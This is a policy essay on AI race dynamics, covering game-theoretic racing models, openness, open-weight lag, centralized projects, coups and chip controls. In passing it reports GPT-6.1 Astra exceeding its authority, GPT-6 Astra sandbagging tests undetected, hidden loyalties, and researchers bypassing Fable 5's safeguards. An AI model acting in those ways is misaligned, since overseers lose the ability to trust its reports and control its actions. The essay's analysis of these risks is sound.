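Their comparison looks a little different in 2026, because one of the main worries is now AI that attacks software. Defenders can fix software faster than almost anything else. If they get a capable model some months before attackers do, they can use it to find flaws and patch them. The same head start would help much less against a new biological virus, since some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine.

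### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

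The maximum *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners gains them little. If *µ* is small, a team that cuts corners can easily beat a more skilled one.

The payoffs depend on enmity, *e*, which also runs from 0 to 1:

- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds.
- It gets 1 − *e* if another team wins and that team's AI succeeds.
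- It gets 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster.

At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, while at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has 0.8, its rival has 0.5 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the rival will choose a safety level below 0.3 to win, because it gets nothing from losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The rival could match that only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the rival would have less to fear from losing, so the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum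 of 1.

The model leaves out publication, but it is easy to add. Suppose the leader publishes its methods and the rival makes up half the gap, raising its capability to 0.65. With enmity still at 1, the leader now has to cut its safety to 0.15, and the chance of disaster rises to 85%. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If publication halved the enmity as well as the gap, the effects would cancel and the risk would stay at 70%. The case against openness therefore depends on publication helping rivals catch up more than it reduces enmity. This seems likely between companies that sell competing products, but less certain between governments that fear each other.

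### More teams, less enmity, more information

The results also depend on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. By lowering its safety by a small amount *ε*, a team raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. The cost is an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

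*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. I calculated the figures from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
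|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. For example, at *µ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

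The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. Whether it is worse for them to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on enmity and on *µ*. Knowing how capable a team is differs from knowing its methods, so public leaderboards could make a race more dangerous even if nobody published any code. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to the ignorant case, because no one knew how hard AI would be. Developers still don't know how far they are from general AI, but they now see their rivals' test scores within days of a release.

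### What the model assumes

These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on a few assumptions. The most important is that everything depends on who finishes first. If the second team to build general AI could also profit well from it, the leader would have less reason to take risks. The current market is closer to this, with several companies selling models of similar ability, although some developers expect that to change with superintelligence.

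The model also treats safety purely as a handicap, though in practice some precautions make a better product. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it went beyond its authorised tasks, and few customers would want an agent that did that. Competition may therefore encourage safety that customers notice, but it protects much less against a rare failure that nobody sees until it is a catastrophe.

Teams in the model can't make binding agreements, and no government can punish a reckless team. They immediately reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way to avoid this outcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also recommend cooperation on safety, because they fear that a race between the United States and China would lead both to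 neglect safety. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the model ends once somebody has built it. This assumption may make openness look safer than it is, because if the winner then released the weights, every other team could cause a disaster of its own.

### The least cautious holder

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a harmful release can happen even when everyone involved means well. Suppose several people hold a result that would do more harm than good if it got out. Each judges it independently and would release it only if she thought this was best for everybody. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 40% with ten people and 92% with fifty.

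These figures are the same as those for ten and fifty laboratories searching for a solution because the formula is the same. Adding laboratories makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, which is enough to solve the problem for everybody, but also that at least one will mistakenly release a dangerous result to everybody.

The most optimistic holder of the research decides whether it is shared, and her estimate of the benefit will usually be too high even if the average estimate is right. Similarly, the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did it, expecting "little harm", and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

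Holders who read the same research and consult the same experts tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a bad release is probably lower than the formula gives. If a result would do more good than harm, having many holders helps, because a few overcautious people can't keep it from everyone else.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could share their evidence, each demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or vote and accept the result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because the decision would rest on an ordinary judgement instead of the most optimistic one. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they had settled on safety rules together.

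Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who could have acquired that ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI developers would have this flaw. It would exclude a researcher who refuses to work on general AI because she thinks it too dangerous, and leave the decision to the people who went ahead.

The formula is also a reason not to hand out vetoes freely. If ten states must all approve a beneficial project and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the project is blocked about 40% of the time. A veto on catastrophic risks would be less likely to block good projects if it required several objections.

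Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle, which is that many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasises the original paper's admission that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential, so some rashness helped correct for that. The objection is a good one against applying the principle to whistleblowers or unfashionable theories, but it is weaker for model weights, because a developer can't recall them once people have made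 copies.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that it makes little sense to be for or against openness as a whole. A developer can share its source code, science, data, safety methods, capabilities or goals, and each has different effects.

He worries most about sharing science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A leader could then find it impossible to pause. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the AI is finished. A leader with a year's advantage could take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a month's advantage would lose the lead to a less careful developer. The same problem arises if safety makes an AI slower. A leader might accept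 running its AI at a hundredth of the speed while looking for a better solution, but only if no rival was close behind.

He thought openness about safety methods was "unambiguously good", as long as developers don't reveal too much else in the process. He also welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance, since rivals who expect to gain from its success have less reason to race against it. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He included data in his list but didn't assess it separately.

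The main argument for openness is that it makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Some people also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom replies that systems built from the same published code may share a flaw, and that several AIs would not necessarily protect people's interests.

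His argument rests partly on the expectation that free access to algorithms would let more developers work near the frontier, because he thought computing power was fairly widely distributed. That expectation now looks doubtful, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Publishing algorithms today would mostly help the few developers that can already afford large training runs, so it would spread power less than its supporters hope. But it could still narrow the gaps among those few, and in the racing model a small lead is enough to make the leader reckless.

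Bostrom also suggested that openness does less harm while advanced AI is far away, because any secret would spread before it mattered. A developer could publish its research early on and withhold it later, roughly as OpenAI did. But if a developer can start withholding research whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that anyone else will share in the final result.

His categories don't include trained weights, which have since become the main subject of the debate. Published weights matter most for misuse, because they let people use a model without paying to train it, while published training methods matter most for racing, because they help competitors build their next models. The risks overlap, since rivals can also build on a released model. Still, a developer worried mainly about racing might reasonably publish its weights and keep its methods secret, while one worried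 about misuse might do the opposite.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The simplest reply to these worries is that secrecy delays others very little. That claim was hard to test when the Brown students copied GPT-2, but researchers now estimate how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page estimated on 29 May that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Both use its Capabilities Index, which measures a model's general ability. In April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. Epoch AI's ranges for the two scores overlap, so a one-month change in the average lag may not mean much.

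The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how well AI models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the lag for AI in general at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

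In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, but it did better than any earlier open model, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI predate GPT-6 Astra, so the lag may have grown since the summer.

Four to seven months is not long, and open developers lag because they have less compute as well as less information, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. If the closed laboratories published their methods, the lag would probably shrink, but nobody knows by how much. However, the estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model is released. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its Navier–Stokes proof, so the best closed developers are further ahead than the estimates suggest.

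The value of a few months' lag depends on what defenders can do in that time. They can patch a great deal of software, but they can't develop most vaccines or change how banks check a customer's identity. AISI warned that the shorter lag gives cyber defenders less time to prepare, The Decoder reports. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, and their safeguards are easier to bypass, because no company controls access to them. But users can also adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

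Shevlane and Dafoe have another answer to the claim that secrecy is pointless. Each developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, but if they all reason this way, they will all publish. Researchers should therefore ask what they would want the whole field to do. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a government with its own AI researchers might manage without a publication, but many less capable attackers could not, so it is a mistake to judge secrecy only by whether it stops the strongest attackers.

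This rule works well in a field whose members can agree on it, but it is harder to apply when the leading open-weight developers are Chinese companies and the leading closed ones are American. If the American companies withhold a dangerous capability and the Chinese companies release it as soon as they have it, withholding it only delays the release by months. The value of secrecy then depends almost entirely on how well defenders use those months.

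### Access for outside researchers

Another reply is that secrecy shuts out people who could make AI safer. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers seriously, including AI-assisted biological weapons. But he argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety is "error correction", not secrecy. He says medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Universities can barely get access to the most advanced AI systems, even though those systems build on their research. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons that would give outside scientists enough compute and state-of-the-art models to work on.

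Bostrom gives a more specific reason to want outsiders involved in safety. A developer soon finds out if its model is less capable than it hoped, because the model fails at tasks, but it may not find out that the model is unsafe until much later. This makes it easier for developers to fool themselves about safety than about capability. Outsiders have less money at stake and are less likely to share the developer's optimism. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform in tests without detection strengthens this argument.

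But this is an argument for giving researchers access, which a developer can do without giving it to everybody. Konwinski himself says he doesn't want "openness at all costs". In aviation, for example, investigators publish detailed reports on crashes so that every airline can learn from them, but engine makers don't have to publish their designs.

A company that grants access can also attach conditions that outsiders can't see. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. A safety researcher whose test looked like a competitor's training run might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model without knowing that the policy had worsened its answers.

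### Publishing some findings and withholding others

A developer can publish what it learns about safety without releasing everything that would help an attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe note that it could release basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained weights and easy-to-use tools separately. It could tell the public that a safeguard fails, with evidence that the problem is real, but tell only other developers how it fails. It could also work harder on defensive tools and release those first. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar effort to limit risks from publishing in biology. After some people thought two studies in the early 2000s could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks and take outside advice on them.

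Safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as work on safety. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which helped start the commercial race. As Grover's makers found, an attacker can practise against a published detector. But a secret detector gets less outside testing, and its makers may trust it too much.

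The developer usually decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it also has commercial reasons to keep the same material secret. OpenAI said it was withholding details of GPT-4 for both competition and safety, but outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered, and the company may not always know either. Altman now regards the caution over GPT-2 as misplaced, although it probably looked sensible to the people deciding in 2019. An independent reviewer who could read the withheld material would be better placed to judge, provided the company did not choose the reviewer.

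## Should one company or one country lead?

If a narrow lead makes a developer reckless, and a mistaken release is more likely when more developers have the technology, an obvious remedy is to have fewer developers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a version of this its first recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI, with multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

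The recommendation mixes two aims. One is to end the race within a country by merging its developers, and the other is to keep that country ahead of other countries. Someone can want either without the other. The United States, for example, leads now while its companies compete fiercely.

### The case for a single leader

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals would choose full safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American government project could do this, though it takes no position on whether there should be one. Frontier developers have published limits beyond which they promise to stop, but a company that stops falls behind those that continue. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. A single project would have no domestic competitor,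 so it could adopt one set of limits and keep to them.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any technician could halt a training run at once, but a longer halt would need more senior approval. Whoever carried out the instruction to halt would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Before each major stage, such as using a new model inside the project, staff would have to convince a supermajority of a board of civilian experts that it was safe. She doubts the science is good enough to make such a case for very advanced models, so she expects the project to need pauses.

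Her argument is weakest where she assumes that ending competition between companies ends the pressure to hurry. The project would probably exist to reach general AI before America's adversaries, and she acknowledges that fear of being overtaken could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. The board might also be less independent than it looks. She suggests appointing its members much like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of those commissioners before his term ended.

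A single project might be easier to guard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. But secrecy and government money did not protect the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on so much information that the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of an American one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, found the effect of a merger on security unclear, because a merged project would have fewer places to attack and more help from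 the state but would also be a more valuable target.

The most attractive argument for a large lead is that the leader could use it to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should race ahead, use part of its lead for extra work on alignment (making AI act as its developers intend), and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm China with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in an administration that talks of "global AI dominance".

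I find this last assumption the least convincing. A government that has raced for years because it thinks coming second is intolerable will find it hard to give up its advantage month by month. It may not have many months to give up, either, if the American lead over China is only about six and a half months. On the other hand, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with competitors close behind, so a developer doesn't always need a monopoly to hold a model back.

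Many supporters of a national lead care less about safety than about who wins. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries the same resources. The coalition would then have military superiority as a threat and could offer other countries a share of AI's benefits as an incentive. Sam Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the choice was between a future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with no third option.

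According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, such views assume that general AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate the world), that it matters enormously who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. If general AI would give its sole controller that advantage, it is reasonable to fear a dictatorship winning, because it could control its population permanently and nobody outside could remove it. A democracy would be a safer winner, provided it stayed a democracy.

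### Power without a check

Elections and courts restrain rulers partly because rulers need other people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power in Moscow, in part because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer depend on people who might refuse. The leader could openly make these systems loyal to himself. A developer could also train a model to have a hidden loyalty that later users would struggle to find. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to out-plan and hack everyone else.

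The last route becomes much easier with a single project, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI. If the government ran that project, the same few people might control both the army and the strongest models.

A coup of this kind requires institutions to give machines a great deal of power and the machines to obey, and neither condition is met yet. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests, so a plotter who relied on a model like it might be unable to control it. But progress on controlling AI would make this danger worse, because a model that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a bad one. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected suggests that auditors could miss a hidden loyalty as well. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them, auditing models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful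 systems. The risk of concentrated power was also the main reason it tentatively opposed merging Western projects.

A merged project might also try fewer ways of making AI safe, although it could avoid this by giving each approach its own team, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. Suppose there are three independent methods of controlling AI and each has a 40% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so trying all three is better than relying on one. But if three competing developers each rely on a different method, the chance that all three are safe is 0.4³, or about 6%. Variety helps if developers find out which method works, and share it, before anyone deploys the others.

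### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Another objection is that rivals would try to stop anyone from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a bid for dominance would be self-defeating. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival would attack the project rather than submit. It could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because every large project is vulnerable to such attacks, any state that bids for dominance should expect to lose what it builds. The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

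This can deter states only if they can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence, which seems doubtful. The public didn't know how capable OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was until the company announced the proof. A foreign intelligence service might know more, but satellite photographs don't reveal better algorithms. Rendall and colleagues add that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing.

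Deterrence could also fail because projects become too well defended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI made projects nearly immune to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a war. They still think deterrence deserves study, because it might buy time when a catastrophe or a rival's dominance looked imminent. Even if MAIM doesn't work as a policy, the possibility of sabotage is a serious problem for anyone who hopes for a long, undisturbed lead.

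### Would a rival hold back too?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game between two countries to argue against racing. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might give, then revise them twice.

| Outcome for one country | Supporter's view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
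| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The first revision lowers the payoff when both countries race, because racing leaves less time for safety research, legislation and calming a nuclear crisis. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. The second revision reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain, since a small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project.

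These revisions are not enough to make holding back the better choice. Even in the last column, if the rival holds back, a country does equally well by racing or holding back, and if the rival races, it does better by racing. The case against racing therefore also depends on the premise that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

The table's numbers give a rough idea of how large that effect would have to be. Let *r* be the chance that the rival races if you do, and *h* the chance that it races if you don't. Racing is worth 3 − 2*r* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3*h*, so holding back is better only if

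*h* < 2*r*/3.

If a rival were 90% likely to race when a country raced, that country's restraint would have to lower the likelihood below 60% to be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is an illustration. They also leave open whether human extinction would be much worse than defeat. If a joint race were worse than losing, a country should hold back even when its rival was certain to race.

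The evidence that countries are racing to build general AI is mixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race had started, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries and many developers released their weights. Rendall and colleagues said much the same of China in October 2026, and they took the US government's looser rules on chip sales as a sign that it wasn't racing consistently either. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But they judge mainly from public statements and behaviour, and a state that wanted to race but was short of chips might look much like one that didn't want to.

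Countries have responded differently to a rival's restraint. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. In September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts about a week later. One country's restraint can lead a rival to follow, but a country would be unwise to count on it. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want ways to verify agreements and punish cheating.

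### How Washington cut off Fable 5

The debate about one country's lead became more concrete in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone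 but kept its older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, the order kept very little from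 attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese company beyond Washington's reach.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious ways round those safeguards, and provide computing power for government research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick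 wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

The order's legal basis is disputed. Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department which powers it had used and whether it had followed the required consultation with other agencies and the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the order covered the models themselves, not any particular output, even though the department has previously said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as releasing it.

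The episode supports both sides of the argument. A government stopped a model within hours, which no international body could have done, and that speed would be valuable if a model were dangerous. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. This order came without public evidence or a review by other agencies.

The case is more awkward for those who want democracies to lead, because in practice the lead belonged to one country's executive. Amodei had imagined a coalition, but the order made no exception for America's allies. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a British MP's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access. The British public had no vote on the order, Parliament had no say beforehand, and apparently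 neither did Congress.

Washington can cut people off from a model that runs on an American company's servers, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Cutting off access also gives other countries a reason to seek alternatives. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

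This will take them a long time. The EU relies on non-EU countries for more than 80% of its technology. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package meant to attract an estimated €422 billion of investment over a decade and triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The Commission hasn't decided how to finance the package.

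### Keeping a lead with chip controls

The United States restricts chip exports to hold back China's AI and military technology, and has done so for longer than it has restricted exports of models. Since October 2023, the rules have scored a chip by multiplying how many trillion operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters need a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if it scores 4,800 or more, and some weaker chips need one too. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and scores about 2,400.

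The first version of the rules, in October 2022, restricted only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which kept most of the power but had slower connections. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1. The 2023 rules closed this loophole, but Washington has since eased licensing for the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100. Under the rule of January 2026, an exporter must have the chips tested in the United States, and the volume of a product it sends to China can be no more than half the volume that goes to American customers.

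The controls have clearly hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. It is harder to say how much of America's lead the controls explain. American companies would probably own more chips than Chinese ones even in a free market, because they spend far more on data centres. Smuggling and distillation have weakened the controls, and Beijing now causes some of the shortage itself by discouraging purchases of American chips. My guess is that the controls have added months rather than years to America's lead.

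Unlike a crash programme, slowing a rival lengthens a lead without making the leader hurry. But it may also make the rival more hostile, and in the racing model added hostility can cancel the benefit of a longer lead. Chip controls are therefore more useful if the government imposing them uses the extra time for safety and can persuade its rival that it isn't seeking domination.

### Several developers with none dominant

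Forethought tentatively prefers several Western projects to a single one. This suggests a middle position in which developers compete but none becomes powerful enough to dominate the others. A president who wanted to misuse AI would need the help of several companies, and a company that wanted to seize power would face others with similar AI. Customers could also leave a developer they distrusted. But this arrangement keeps the race going, and by design no developer has a large lead that it could use to take more time on safety.

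Within one country, a government can do a good deal about that. Hastings-Woodhouse's common limits don't require a single project if a regulator can make every developer stop at the same point. Airlines, for example, compete on price but can't gain an edge by skipping inspections. After the Fable episode, Anthropic asked for such rules to be written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Good domestic rules could therefore provide much of the safety benefit of a single project without putting all the power in one place.

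However, they would not slow a foreign developer. Having several American developers also does little to check the American government. The month Washington cut off Fable 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal. If one government can restrict all the leading developers, competition between them protects the public more from the companies than from the government.

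A fuller balance of power would need strong developers in several countries. Bengio told *Fortune* that he didn't want a world with "two hegemons who each control part" of it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Pooling compute would weaken Washington's control over everyone's access to AI, but a consortium that reached the frontier would be another competitor that neither American nor Chinese regulators could force to slow down.

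Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, would rather Europe stayed out of the race. She suggests building smaller, more efficient models that run in modest data centres, and forming alliances with like-minded countries. This could protect a hospital from suddenly losing its software, and it wouldn't add another contender for superintelligence. It would also leave the decision about whether to build superintelligence with the United States and China.

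## What has international scientific collaboration achieved, and how far does it reach in AI?

The United States and China could make some decisions about AI together. Governments have collaborated on science before, sometimes with states they distrusted, and people debating AI often cite three examples. Many admire CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is many years late. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, failed at the United Nations and was never carried out.

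### CERN, ITER and the Baruch Plan

| | CERN | ITER | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research in particle physics | Show that fusion can release ten times the power used to heat the fuel | Prevent atomic weapons and spread atomic power |
| Members | 12 European states in 1954, 25 by 2025 | China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States | Open to all states; 12 negotiated |
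| Cost | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year | About €5 billion expected in 2006, roughly €25 billion by 2024 | None, since it never began |
| Who decides | A council with one vote per state | A council of the seven members, mostly by consensus | An international authority, with no veto over punishments |
| Military value | Very small | Small | Decisive |
| Commercial value | Mostly indirect | Possibly huge, but decades away | Expected to be large and soon |
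| Outcome | Major discoveries over seventy years | Still under construction | Deadlock, then an arms race |

European physicists wanted CERN because no country in Western Europe could easily afford accelerators like the ones American laboratories were building. The American physicist Isidor Rabi helped them in June 1950 by persuading a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional laboratories. The historian John Krige argues in *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe* (2006) that this also served American foreign policy, because it strengthened friendly countries and tied German physicists to the West. To keep the work harmless, the founders left nuclear reactors, which had military uses, to national programmes. The convention they signed in 1953 also rules out work for military requirements and requires CERN to publish its results.

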